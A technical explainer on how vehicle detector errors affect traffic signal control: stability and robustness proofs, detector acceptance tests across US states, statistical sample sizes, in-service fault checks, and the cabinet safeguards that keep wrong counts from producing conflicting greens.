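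Glare that comes and goes makes the share of vehicles counted change over time, which none of these theorems covers. Queues at the two-approach junction can still stay bounded. Suppose each count is always between 60 and 100% of the true queue. The served queue is then at least 60% as long as the longer one. Once the longer queue reaches 20, the served one holds at least 12, which is enough to use the whole green, so 12 vehicles leave, only 10 arrive and the total falls. This reasoning works for an isolated junction, but in a network a wrong choice can also send vehicles towards a road that is already congested.

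A dead detector, by contrast, can keep an approach from ever being served. If the detector on one approach always reads zero and the other approach receives five vehicles before every decision, the controller always gives the second approach the green. The unserved queue grows by 600 vehicles an hour, although a timetable could easily serve both approaches. *A Cooperative Perception Environment for Traffic Operations and Control* (2022) describes a milder form of this problem in simulated max-pressure control. When few vehicles are connected, a phase may have none, and the controller then doesn't serve it.

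On a real street, the error is limited, because a sensor can't miss more than 12 vehicles on a road that holds 12. The theorem still doesn't apply there, because it assumes that roads never fill up. Al Asif and colleagues call that assumption fundamental to the usual proof of stability. Because real roads do fill up, researchers usually test max-pressure control on them in simulation, with a limited number of demand patterns.

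Another proof allows large individual errors as long as the estimates are unbiased, meaning that errors average out to zero. A camera that only ever misses vehicles doesn't meet this condition. The proof is for a controller by Xiao and colleagues that estimates queues, turning ratios and discharge rates as it runs. Li and colleagues describe it in their 2020 paper on backpressure, another name for max-pressure control. They also cite a version of max-pressure control that is provably stable on roads of limited length. Nobody seems to have combined such a proof with realistic detector errors.

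### When the decision can't change

Most learned controllers have no stability proof to extend to sensor error, but one can still prove that an error of a certain size can't change a particular decision.

Suppose a controller computes a value for each phase and chooses the highest. Let m be the margin between the best and second-best phase, and let e be the size of the sensor error. If each value changes by at most L per unit of error, the best phase loses at most Le and any other gains at most Le. The gap after the error is therefore at least

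$$m-2Le$$

which is positive whenever

$$e<\frac{m}{2L}$$

A rule that serves the longer of two queues has L = 1 if e is the largest error in either count. With queues of 12 and 9 vehicles, the margin is 3, so the decision stays the same for errors below 1.5 vehicles. Miscounting both queues by two vehicles can change the decision, but miscounting both by one can't.

The same argument holds when m is the margin computed from the sensor reading, so a deployed controller can use it without knowing the true margin. If the error is known to be below m/(2L), the controller would have chosen the same phase on the true state. It could run this check before every decision.

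Max-pressure control is more sensitive because each pressure combines several queues. In the earlier example with pressures of 9 and 8, each phase serves two movements, and each movement has an upstream and a downstream term. If every count can be wrong by one vehicle, each pressure can be wrong by four, so L = 4. The margin is 1, so the certified error is only an eighth of a vehicle. Max-pressure control can flip often and still keep queues finite, so stability doesn't require every decision to be safe in this way.

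For a neural network, a simple value for L is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can amplify a change. If the network has three layers and each can at most double a change, L is at most 8. A margin of 1.6 then certifies errors below 0.1. If error size is the square root of the sum of the squared lane errors, a miscount of one vehicle in each of ten lanes has a size of about 3.2, far outside the certified range. Layers seldom all amplify a real change by their maximum, so the network may tolerate much larger errors than this calculation can prove.

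Designers can limit the amplification L during training with a method called spectral normalisation. But training has to increase the ratio of the margin m to L, not just reduce L. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten, for example, also divides L and every margin by ten, so the certified error doesn't change.

### Interval bounds

A more exact method carries a range of possible readings through the network. Suppose the counts on two approaches are 12 and 9, and each may be wrong by one. The first is between 11 and 13, and the second is between 8 and 10. If a unit subtracts the second count from the first, its result is between 1 and 5. Repeating this for every unit gives a range for each phase's value. If the bottom of the chosen phase's range is above the top of every other phase's range, no error within the limits can change the decision.

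This check can fail even when a flip is impossible. Suppose the network gives the first phase a value of 4h and the second a value of 3h − 1. Their ranges, 4 to 20 and 2 to 14, overlap, so the check fails. But both values depend on the same h, and the difference between them, h + 1, is always at least 2. Bounding the difference directly therefore proves that a flip is impossible.

The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) distinguishes two ways to use such bounds. A simple check flags a decision as unsafe without suggesting an alternative. An algorithm called CARRL takes a known limit on the input error and looks for the action with the highest worst-case value within that limit. If serving one approach is worth between 4 and 20 and serving the other between 6 and 9, CARRL chooses the second. This protects against the worst case but can be too cautious if the worst case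 is rare.

A controller can also be trained to make decisions that are easy to certify. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) updates a controller using the whole set of allowed errors at once. According to the paper, the single worst error is often too hard to compute.

No published traffic signal controller appears to have a certificate of this kind. According to *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026), researchers have only recently applied ideas from robust reinforcement learning to traffic signals, mostly to handle sensor noise and other observation disturbances. That paper addresses shifts in traffic demand.

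A certificate would be most useful for small miscounts. If a failed detector misses a queue of 12 vehicles, few decisions have a margin large enough to tolerate the error. A certificate also guarantees only that the error doesn't change the decision, so a poorly trained controller could make the same bad choice with perfect sensors.

### What wrong decisions can cost

Proving a limit on performance requires a model of what happens after a decision changes. In the standard model, described in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), the true state determines how the system evolves, but the controller acts on a false state within a fixed distance of the true one. The false state is the most damaging one within that distance, so any limit proved this way also holds for any other error within that distance, including random ones.

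*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) limits the loss of total future reward in this model. Let N(s) be the set of readings that the controller might receive in state s, and let D be the largest difference between its choice probabilities on a true state and on any reading in that state's set. (If a controller chooses a phase with a probability of 70% on the true state and 65% on the false one, and there is only one other phase, the difference is 0.05.) With R_max as the largest possible reward in absolute terms, the loss is at most

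$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

At a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is about 19,800 × R_max × D. If rewards run from −R_max to 0, as they do when the reward is a negative delay, the total discounted reward cannot fall below −100 × R_max. The formula therefore gives no information unless D is below about 0.5%. The controllers in the MDRC tests were trained with γ = 0.8, which would require D to be below about 12%.

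Many signal controllers always choose the phase with the highest value, so D is either 0 or 1. If no allowed error can flip any decision, the loss is zero, which the certificate for an unchanged decision already implies. If an allowed error can flip the decision in even one state, D is 1 and the formula is useless. R_max is also a problem, because a reward based on queue length has no maximum if queues have no limit.

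A sharper calculation adds up the costs of the wrong decisions. Let g be the most that one wrong decision can cost if every later decision is correct, and let f be the share of decisions that are wrong. The average loss per decision is then at most

$$f\,g$$

The formula still holds when errors recur, provided that g applies to every traffic state the errors lead to. In the earlier example, one wrong choice caused a loss of 270 vehicle-seconds. If that were the largest possible loss and 5% of decisions were wrong, the average loss would be at most 13.5 vehicle-seconds per decision, or about two seconds for each of the six vehicles that arrive between decisions.

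The difficulty is proving a value for g. A wrong choice may add 270 vehicle-seconds of delay at a quiet junction and far more when it blocks the junction behind. Earlier errors can also cause the congestion that makes the next one add more delay. Nobody has published a proven limit on g for a realistic network. Such a limit, together with a limit on f, would give a usable guarantee on delay.

The 2020 paper also proves that, under the most damaging errors, there may be no single best rule among those that use only the current reading. It suggests using earlier readings as well, which fits the finding that memory helped HALight cope with missing lanes.

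### Conformal prediction

All these certificates need a limit on the sensor error. Conformal prediction can supply one that holds with a chosen probability, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. An engineer compares the detector's counts with the true counts on n occasions and sorts the errors by size. For a failure rate of δ, the limit is the error at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

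where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 comparisons and δ = 10%, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is three vehicles, the next count will be within three vehicles of the truth with a probability of at least 90%.

*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that the bound's position among the sorted errors can't be greater than n, the number of comparisons. A stricter guarantee therefore needs more comparisons. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% takes at least 99, and 0.1% takes at least 999.

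For a decision that depends on ten lanes, separate 90% limits are not enough. If the lanes exceed their limits at different times, at least one could always be outside its limit. The engineer should instead record the largest error in any lane on each occasion and set a 90% limit on those errors. If that limit is below m/(2L), the decision is certified, and every lane's error is within the limit on at least 90% of occasions.

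The guarantee is an average over all conditions. If fog covers a junction 5% of the time, the limit could fail throughout the fog and still hold 90% of the time overall. The guarantee also requires future errors to resemble those in the sample. *CONTINA* (2025), which forecasts traffic demand, notes that changing traffic patterns break this condition. A remedy is to widen the predicted range when it misses the true value too often and narrow it when it misses too rarely.

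This remedy works for forecasts because the traffic eventually arrives and the software can check its prediction. It is much harder to apply to detectors, because the true count stays unknown without a second, reliable sensor. If a camera misses 40% of vehicles both when the software makes a forecast and when it checks the result, the range will adapt to the camera's readings and fail to cover the true count.

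The closest use of conformal prediction in signal control is for traffic forecasts. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) forecasts traffic in 293 grid cells and passes the forecasts and their uncertainty to a learned controller for 16 junctions. The controller also receives local queues and waiting times, but the conformal ranges don't cover errors in these inputs.

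Chandra and colleagues also use spectral normalisation, but they use it to limit how much errors in a learned traffic model can undermine their stability argument. Their use of it doesn't certify that a sensor error leaves the phase unchanged. They report a "safety rate" of 95.2% for their controller, compared with 69% for a standard method. This rate is based on constraints on queues, waiting times and throughput, so "safety" here means efficiency rather than avoiding collisions.

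*When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) cites conformal methods but doesn't use its calibration data to select the control. No published work appears to use conformal prediction to limit detector error at a signal.

### MDRC's recovery bound

Li and colleagues prove a limit on the error of MDRC, their method of repairing sensor readings. It concerns the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which measures how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. If p₀ is the distribution of true readings and q₀ that of repaired ones, then

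$$W_2(p_0,q_0)\le C_{\text{score}}\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}}+C_{\text{disc}}\,\Delta t+C_{\text{init}}\,W_2(p_T,q_T)$$

The first term depends on how well the network learned to remove noise. The second comes from removing the noise in a limited number of steps, and gets smaller as the steps do. The third depends on how far the starting point of the repair is from the one that the theory assumes. (The printed proof ends with μ in place of Δt, although Li and colleagues explain that μ is a separate training setting. This looks like a slip.)

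A small distance means that the repaired readings are realistic as a group, but individual readings can still be wrong. Suppose the true queues at two approaches are 12 and 0 vehicles half the time, and 0 and 12 the other half. If the repair always swaps them, the repaired readings have exactly the same distribution as the true ones, so the distance is zero. Yet every count is off by 12, and a rule that serves the longer queue always chooses the empty approach.

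The bound therefore can't limit delay. It doesn't account for the controller's margins, the effect of a wrong phase or the growth of queues. To connect it to delay, Li and colleagues would need to limit the error of each repaired reading given the true state at that moment, then show how much delay the remaining errors can cause. They claim only to limit recovery error, and they measure travel time separately in simulation.

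The paper also doesn't give numerical values for the constants, so the formula can't be used to calculate even the distance. The proof covers the ordinary process of removing noise from a whole reading, but not the step that holds the readings from working sensors fixed while the model fills in the missing ones. It therefore doesn't directly cover dead sensors, where MDRC's average advantage over RobustLight was largest.

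## How is a detector's error rate measured and held below a limit?

The certificates in the previous section all require a limit on sensor error. An engineer can establish one by comparing a detector with a more reliable reference, vehicle by vehicle, and can keep the error below it by checking the detector after installation. Transport agencies test detectors before buying them, but their pass marks differ greatly, and under one state's formula a detector that never reports anything could pass on a quiet street.

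### Five days in College Station

*Proposed Test Protocol for Video Imaging Detection at Intersection Stop Lines* (Middleton, Longmire and colleagues, 2010) describes a test for the cameras that Texas uses at signals. A computer in the roadside cabinet records when each camera call and each loop call starts and ends, using a single clock because separate clocks drift apart. Software then matches the two records vehicle by vehicle, and staff check the results on video.

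An old loop may be unreliable too, so Middleton and colleagues advise testing it first. Agencies often wire several loops to one cable, so the test may require rewiring them to give each loop its own signal.

Middleton and colleagues tested what existing equipment could achieve by comparing an Autoscope camera system with loops for 12 daytime hours on each of five days in 2009. The last column of the table counts vehicles that the camera merged with the vehicle in front.

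| Day | Loop count | Camera count | Missed | False | Dropped | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | 1,829 | 1,760 | 262 (14.3%) | 261 | 43 | 111 |
| 14 June | 1,647 | 1,603 | 289 (17.5%) | 283 | 40 | 83 |
| 2 August | 1,953 | 1,826 | 284 (14.5%) | 287 | 55 | 86 |
| 3 August | 1,686 | 1,643 | 158 (9.4%) | 167 | 23 | 58 |
| 4 August | 2,560 | 2,260 | 328 (12.8%) | 333 | 73 | 206 |

Comparing totals would have hidden most of these errors, as with Peek's dawn results in Illinois. On 3 August the camera's total was only 2.6% below the loop's.

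False calls nearly equalled missed calls every day. Their daily totals never differed by more than nine, whereas a difference of around 20 would be typical if the two kinds of error arose independently. A common cause probably produces both. For instance, a car near a lane line may trigger the neighbouring zone instead of its own, which adds a missed call in one lane and a false call in the other. The matching software could also be responsible, if it counts a badly timed camera call as one false call and one missed call. In that case, the table overstates how many vehicles the camera missed. Middleton and colleagues point out how close the totals are but don't explain why.

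The categories also don't fully account for the camera's counts. If the camera counted each dropped vehicle again when it re-detected the vehicle, the categories explain the 13 June counts exactly but leave 172 vehicles unexplained on 4 August.

On average, camera calls started about 0.4 seconds later than loop calls and ended about 0.9 seconds later. The controller therefore measures the gaps between vehicles as shorter than they are, so actuated control may hold a green too long.

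### Limits fitted to the devices

From these results, Middleton and colleagues proposed limits for each detection zone. A camera could miss up to 17 vehicles per 100, or 200 per 1,000, and the same limits applied to false calls. It could drop up to 3 calls per 100 vehicles, or 30 per 1,000.

On the worst days in College Station, the camera missed 17.5% of vehicles and dropped 2.9%. Middleton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits therefore describe what devices could do in 2009. They did not derive the limits from delay or from what any controller needs. Whether a learned controller can tolerate 17% missed calls depends on which vehicles the camera misses, as the earlier example with queues of 12 and 9 showed.

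The limit for missed and false calls is 17% with a 100-vehicle sample and 20% with a 1,000-vehicle sample. A stricter limit for the smaller sample can make sense, because a bad device is more likely to pass a small test by luck. If errors are independent, a camera that misses 20% of vehicles passes the 100-vehicle test 27% of the time and the 1,000-vehicle test about half the time. But a camera that misses 17% passes the small test 56% of the time and the large one more than 99% of the time, so its vendor would do better to ask for the large one. Middleton and colleagues give no reason for the difference, and their limit on dropped calls is 3% for both sample sizes.

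The limits apply only during green, when a missed call may end the green too early. A missed call during red can be worse, because the driver may not get a green at all. The protocol also leaves out merged vehicles, on the grounds that merging is inherent to cameras and mostly affects efficiency. Merging matters more for a learned controller that needs lane counts. In College Station, it peaked at 8% of vehicles on the busiest day.

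### What agencies require

The Indiana Department of Transportation's *Procedure for Evaluating Vehicle Detection Performance* (2015) is much stricter. Over 24 hours, a detection zone may have no missed calls during yellow or red, at most 10 during green, and at most 20 false calls. The College Station camera had 158 missed calls in 12 hours on its best day, so it would have failed even if those calls were spread over several lanes.

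The procedure has a standard class of detector and a lower class for places where a standard detector isn't feasible. Both classes have the same error limits but different timing rules. During green, a standard detector must respond within 0.1 seconds in 85% of cases, compared with one second for the lower class. A false call from a lower-class detector counts only if it lasts more than five seconds, so a camera in that class could place any number of four-second false calls without exceeding the limit of 20.

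Indiana has a separate approval for detectors used for counting. Their counts must be within 10% of the true number over 24 hours and over any interval that contains 50 vehicles. This requirement is closer to what a learned controller needs, but it doesn't limit the error in a single queue of 12 vehicles.

Florida law requires every traffic signal device sold or installed in the state to meet state specifications and appear on an approved list. FDOT's *Product Compliance Matrices and Supplemental Requirements*, from Florida's transportation department, has separate checklists for loops, video, radar, lidar, magnetometers and pedestrian detectors. The 2015 edition of FDOT's *Section 660 Vehicle Detection System* required detectors of vehicle presence to be 98% accurate. If T is the time monitored and E is the total duration of missed and false calls, then

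$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{T-E}{T}\times 100\%$$

This formula is lenient on quiet streets. Suppose 40 cars a day use a side street and each waits 30 seconds. A dead detector there would be in error for only 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the formula would rate it 98.6% accurate. The same section describes accuracy as the difference between measured and true traffic volume, which would give this detector a score of zero. FDOT reissues its specifications regularly, and the current edition took effect in July 2026, so the 98% figure may no longer apply.

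The Georgia Department of Transportation's *Detection Systems Standard Operating Guide* (2022) requires 99% accuracy. Over 24 hours, the number of calls for each phase can be at most 1% too low or 3% too high. The guide defines the deviation as overcounts plus undercounts, but its instructions for calculating accuracy say to subtract the true total from the detector's total. A detector that misses 140 of 1,000 vehicles and places 140 false calls therefore has a deviation of 28% under the definition but zero under the instructions.

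| Requirement | Missed calls | False calls | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas proposal, 2010 | 17 per 100 vehicles, or 200 per 1,000 | Same | Daylight |
| Indiana, 2015 | None on yellow or red, 10 on green in 24 hours | 20 in 24 hours | A full day, plus long shadows and a wet night |
| Florida, 2015 | Wrong at most 2% of the time, with false calls included | Included with missed calls | Nine periods across the day and night |
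| Georgia, 2022 | Net count at most 1% too low | Net count at most 3% too high | A full day, which the vendor may ask to postpone in bad weather |

A buyer can also write its own requirements. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Highway Traffic Monitoring Devices* (2006) explains how to put the required accuracy and operating conditions into a purchase order. Its companion, *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Performance of Highway Traffic Monitoring Devices* (2024), describes two field tests. New designs undergo a type-approval test with every expected class of vehicle, and approved devices undergo a verification test when installed at a new site or repaired.

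The German Federal Highway Research Institute's *Technical delivery terms for route stations* are a standard for traffic control systems on federal trunk roads. *Vergleich der Detektoren für die Verkehrserfassung an signalisierten Knotenpunkten*, by Ungureanu, Ilić and colleagues, compares detectors for signalised junctions and scores their calls and counts separately, which helps a buyer whose learned controller needs counts.

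None of these pass marks comes from a calculation of how much error a controller can tolerate. After testing nine sensors in Idaho, Zender and colleagues concluded that the agency operating a signal must set the acceptable level of error and should include performance standards when it invites bids.

### How many vehicles a test needs

A detector can pass a short test by luck. If it misses each vehicle independently with probability p, it detects all n vehicles in a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

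$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector misses none of n vehicles and its errors are independent, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. An engineer therefore needs about 300 vehicles without a miss to show that a detector misses less than 1% of vehicles. In the Illinois test at cloudy noon, Autoscope detected all 2,070 vehicles at the stop line. If its errors were independent, its miss rate was below about 0.15%, though only for those lanes in that light.

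A test that allows no misses often rejects good detectors. The next table gives the number of vehicles needed to show a miss rate below 1% when the test allows some misses, and the chance that two good detectors pass.

| Misses allowed | Vehicles needed | Detector that misses 0.1% passes | Detector that misses 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 475 | 92% | 31% |
| 3 | 775 | 99% | 46% |
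| 10 | 1,700 | Over 99% | 76% |

A detector that misses exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each of these tests. Longer tests therefore protect the buyer just as well, and they are fairer to the vendor because a detector that misses less than 1% is more likely to pass.

The Indiana Department of Transportation allows a detector no missed calls on red in a 24-hour test, but what a pass shows about the miss rate depends on how many vehicles arrive on red. The upper bound on the miss rate is 0.6% with 500 arrivals but about 10% with 30, so a quiet side street may need a test of ten days or more.

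The 2015 Florida specification also included a short test after installation, with five minutes of observation at a busy time, five at a quiet time and at least three detections for each phase. Three detections without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below 63%. A detector that randomly misses half of all vehicles would detect three in a row one time in eight. This test can find a disconnected cable or a camera that points at the wrong lane, but it can't verify 98% accuracy.

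False calls can happen at any time, not just in a fixed number of trials, so their limit is a rate per hour or day. A detector that places 20 false calls in 24 hours just meets Indiana's limit, but if the calls are independent, its long-run average could be as high as 29 a day at 95% confidence.

### Errors that come in clusters

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but the College Station results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. With independent errors and about 1,900 vehicles a day, the daily miss rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. The five daily rates have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so their variance is roughly 13 times what independent errors would produce. The 9,675 vehicles in the test therefore give an estimate of the miss rate about as precise as 750 independent ones would.

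The average miss rate over the five days was 13.7%. If the errors were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 0.7 percentage points. Treating each day as a single observation gives a margin of 3.7 points, for a range of 10% to 17.4%. Even this range applies only to summer days like those in the test.

Errors can also cluster within a queue, as when a truck hides several cars behind it. If a test covers n vehicles in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group, the effective sample size is roughly

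$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Errors are independent at ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 the detector either catches or misses each group as a whole. If a test covers 300 vehicles in 30 queues of ten and ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is about 55 vehicles. A perfect score then puts an upper bound of about 5.5% on the miss rate, instead of 1%.

Faults that last all day are the extreme case, because each day then counts as one observation, however many vehicles pass. To show with 95% confidence that a camera fails on fewer than one day in twenty, an engineer needs 59 days without a failure. A 24-hour acceptance test provides only one of those days, so most of the evidence has to come from monitoring the camera in service.

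### Light, weather and lane

The FDOT specification weighted nine observation periods by the hours they represented, so dawn and dusk each counted for 2 parts in 96. A camera that was wrong 40% of the time at dawn and dusk, and never otherwise, would have scored 98.3% and passed. *Proposed Concept for Specifying Vehicle Detection Performance* notes that buyers have sometimes specified one accuracy value for several kinds of weather, light and traffic.

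A stratified test avoids this by setting a separate limit for each combination of conditions that matters. In the Illinois tests, separate limits would have exposed Autoscope's jump in false calls at dawn, and separate results for each lane would have shown that it occurred mainly in the centre lane.

The number of vehicles needed rises quickly. A junction with ten lanes, tested by day, at dawn, at night and in rain, has 40 combinations of lane and condition, which require 12,000 vehicles at 300 each. The time needed to observe them can be a bigger obstacle than the number. If a left-turn lane serves 15 vehicles an hour and dawn lasts half an hour, observing 300 vehicles there at dawn takes 40 mornings. An agency can reduce the work by concentrating on the combinations that had problems in earlier tests, or by accepting a weaker limit in the quietest lanes.

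ASTM International says a test may include dawn, dusk, night, sun glint, rain, fog or dust, and snow, and it describes weather by measurements such as rainfall rate and visibility. The Indiana procedure includes two hours of sunshine with shadows extending at least 1.8 metres into the next lane, and two hours of darkness with wet pavement and headlights. It also requires a rural site without street lighting. But it has no separate test for snow or fog, in which the Illinois cameras performed worst. In Georgia, a vendor may ask to reschedule the test in bad weather, so the results may cover only fair weather.

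### Checks in service

Three simple checks can run all the time without a reference detector, and they look for no activity, constant presence and erratic counts.

The first raises an alarm when a detector has reported nothing for too long. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate λ, the chance that none arrives during a time t is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

For this chance to be one in a million, λt must be about 14. That takes four minutes in a lane with 200 vehicles an hour and three and a half hours in a lane with four. At a stop line, the time limit must also exceed the longest red, because the first waiting car occupies the detector and no new call can begin. A single limit for the whole city would either raise false alarms on side streets every night or leave a dead detector on a main road unnoticed for hours.

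The check for constant presence raises an alarm when a call lasts much longer than the longest red. It can catch a stuck-on detector or a camera that places constant calls in fog, though a broken-down car also sets it off. It may miss a detector that sticks for two minutes at a time.

The check for erratic counts flags impossibly high numbers. If a lane can discharge at most one vehicle every two seconds, a detector that reports 60 in a minute must be wrong. But the check misses a loop that counts each truck twice in light traffic, because the total stays far below the limit of 30 vehicles a minute.

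Software can also check whether a detector's numbers are consistent. *Überarbeitung und Aktualisierung des Merkblattes für die Ausstattung von Verkehrsrechner- und Unterzentralen*, a German report on guidelines for traffic control centres, includes the rule that if the total count is zero, the car and truck counts must also be zero. This rule catches garbled data, but it misses a dead detector that reports only zeros, because those zeros are consistent.

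A stronger check of this kind combines flow, speed and occupancy, which is the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector:

$$\text{effective length}=\frac{\text{speed}\times\text{occupancy}}{\text{flow}}$$

Suppose vehicles pass at 15 metres per second, one every six seconds on average, and the detector is occupied 8% of the time. The effective length is 15 × 0.08 × 6 = 7.2 metres, which is reasonable for a car plus the detection zone. If the loop starts counting some vehicles as two and its count is 50% too high, the calculated length falls to 4.8 metres. The check needs a separate measurement of speed and works best upstream, where traffic moves freely.

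Comparing two detectors can reveal errors that don't show up in either one's data alone. If an advance detector counts 400 vehicles in an hour and the stop-line detector counts 340, at least one is probably wrong, unless vehicles turn off in between. A third detector further downstream can show which. The comparison is more useful between different kinds of detectors, because similar devices can share the same error.

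Once a check has identified a fault, the controller can switch to its fallback.

### Slow drift

Many monitoring programs compare a detector with its own recent history, so they miss gradual change. Suppose software raises an alarm when a weekly count falls 20% below the average of the previous four weeks. If dirt on a lens reduces the count by 1% a week, each new count is only about 2.5% below that average, and the alarm never sounds, even though the camera counts 41% fewer vehicles after a year.

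The ratio between the counts of two detectors on the same road reveals a decline in one of them more reliably than a fixed baseline from the week of installation. Counts also move away from a fixed baseline when demand changes, such as when a school closes or a new shop opens, but these changes affect both detectors.

A cumulative sum can then detect a shift that is too small to stand out on any single day. Let dₜ be the shortfall of one detector relative to the other on day t, in percentage points below its usual level. The software updates

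$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+d_t-k)$$

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating.

Suppose the daily shortfall normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a fault adds 3 points. With k = 1.5 and h = 15, the sum rises by an average of 1.5 points a day after the fault begins and reaches the threshold in about ten days. A rule that raises an alarm on any single day with a shortfall above 9 points would take about 44 days on average. Both rules raise a false alarm about once every two or three years if the daily variations are independent and follow a bell curve.

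Even this method can't find an error that was present from the start or that affects both detectors equally. If neither loop ever registers a motorcycle, their ratio doesn't change. Only an occasional comparison with an independent record, such as video, can find these errors. VideoSync, a tool that Caltrans described in 2024, makes the video comparison easier. Checking 25 vehicles per lane each month gives 300 a year, which is enough to show a miss rate below 1% if the detector misses none of them and doesn't change during the year.

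A software update can change how a detector performs. The Indiana Department of Transportation requires the vendor of any detector other than a loop to submit new video after every firmware change, showing that the detector still meets the limits over a full day, in long shadows and on a wet night. An agency with a learned controller has a further reason to repeat the test, because an update may change which vehicles a camera misses without changing how many. A controller trained on the old pattern of errors may then perform worse even though the detector still passes.

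## Which errors do signal-safety standards and laws guard against?

Signal-safety standards mainly guard against wrong signals, such as two conflicting greens, a red lamp that stays dark or a yellow that ends too soon. They do little about wrong vehicle counts, because a count normally affects only which lawful signal comes next. Some detector errors are still dangerous, because they can cause the signal to turn yellow when a fast truck is too close to stop comfortably and too far away to get through, even if the signal's sequence and timing are correct.

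### Timing limits in the cabinet

A learned controller's request reaches the lamps only through the signal controller in the roadside cabinet, which applies its own time limits.

The minimum green gives drivers time to react. Typical values in FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* are 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 mph (64 km/h), and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A green that ends sooner than drivers expect increases the risk of rear-end crashes. The minimum can also make up for missing detection. If an approach has only an upstream detector, the controller can't tell whether the vehicles between that detector and the stop line have left. The manual therefore recommends a minimum green, in seconds, of

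$$G=3+2n$$

where n is the number of vehicles that fit in that space. A detector 46 metres back leaves room for six, so the minimum is 15 seconds.

Yellow has to last long enough for a driver either to stop or to reach the junction. The usual formula is

$$Y=t+\frac{v}{2a}$$

where t is the reaction time, v the speed and a a comfortable rate of braking. With the customary American values of 1 second and 3.05 metres per second squared, traffic at 80 km/h needs 4.6 seconds. The speed in the formula matters a lot. Under Caltrans' *Steady (Stop-And-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of California's signal rules, engineers base the minimum yellow for through traffic on the speed that 85% of free-flowing drivers don't exceed, rounded up to the next 5 mph. If the posted limit is higher, they use that instead.

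An all-red interval then lets the last vehicles leave the intersection before the next green begins. Pedestrian clearance time, which starts when the walk signal ends, lets people on foot finish crossing. American engineers usually assume a walking speed of 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) per second, so a 17-metre crossing needs about 16 seconds.

California's rules for requests that buses and fire engines send to traffic signals are a useful model for limiting a learned controller. A bus that asks for priority can't make the signal controller shorten a yellow, the all-red after it or a pedestrian clearance. A fire engine can shorten the pedestrian clearance but not the yellow. A learned controller that saves drivers a few seconds should have no more power over these intervals than a bus does. Chen and colleagues expect that cities won't trust learned controllers unless they are assured that the controllers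 respect such limits.

### Why a wrong count should not produce conflicting greens

Suppose a camera reports an empty left-turn lane where 12 cars are waiting, and the learned rule gives the next green to the cross street. The signal controller waits for the current minimum green to end, runs the yellow and the all-red, and then starts the cross-street green. The 12 drivers lose time, but every signal they see is correct. If the learned program failed completely and sent a command for two conflicting greens at once, the controller would reject it, because its table lists which phases may run together.

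The conflict monitor is a second safeguard. FHWA defines it as a device that detects and responds to improper or conflicting signals and improper voltages. It measures the voltages on the wires to the lamps and doesn't use vehicle counts, so a counting error can't affect its checks. Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, the manual for one such device, lists the causes it is meant to detect: a faulty controller, faulty switches in the lamp circuits and wrong wiring. EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* explains that when the monitor detects a fault, it cuts the power to a relay, and the cabinet's wiring then switches the signals to flashing. The signals should also switch to flashing if the monitor itself loses power.

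Conflicting greens can appear and persist only if the controller or its wiring fails and the monitor fails to detect it. Neither failure depends on how many cars a camera counted, provided the learned program cannot bypass or alter the controller's safeguards or the monitor. If a designer lets the program write directly to the lamp outputs or change the stored yellow times, the monitor is the only protection left.

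The monitor checks much less than the controller does. Under the US standard NEMA TS 2, it flags a yellow shorter than about 2.7 seconds. A three-second yellow on the 80 km/h road above would pass, although drivers there need 4.6 seconds. The monitor also doesn't account for how long a slow pedestrian needs to cross.

Many junctions also allow some conflicts on purpose. Drivers may turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic, or turn across a crossing while pedestrians have a walk signal. The monitor treats these combinations as compatible, so drivers and pedestrians have to watch for each other. Some signals may have no monitor. In an official interpretation of the 2009 US manual, FHWA said that the manual recommends conflict monitors for temporary and portable signals but does not require them. A city that tests a learned controller on temporary equipment should therefore check that the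 cabinet has one.

### Automatic calls, timetables and flashing

The usual response to a single failed detector is recall, the mildest fallback, which automatically places a call for the phase in every cycle. A minimum recall gives the phase at least its minimum green, and a maximum recall gives it the full maximum green. Both waste time when the approach is empty, but they prevent drivers from being stuck at a red light indefinitely. The maximum green also limits the harm from a stuck-on detector, because it ends the green even if the false call continues.

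Conventional detection equipment often enters this fallback automatically. Many loop units place a constant call when the loop breaks, as two of the Illinois cameras did in dense fog. In the simulations described earlier, by contrast, a failed detector nearly always read zero. For actuated control, a constant call is the safer failure because it guarantees a green. It doesn't guarantee one under a learned controller that needs lane counts, because the call could mean one car or twelve. The designer has to decide how the learned rule handles a constant call, or bypass the rule for that approach.

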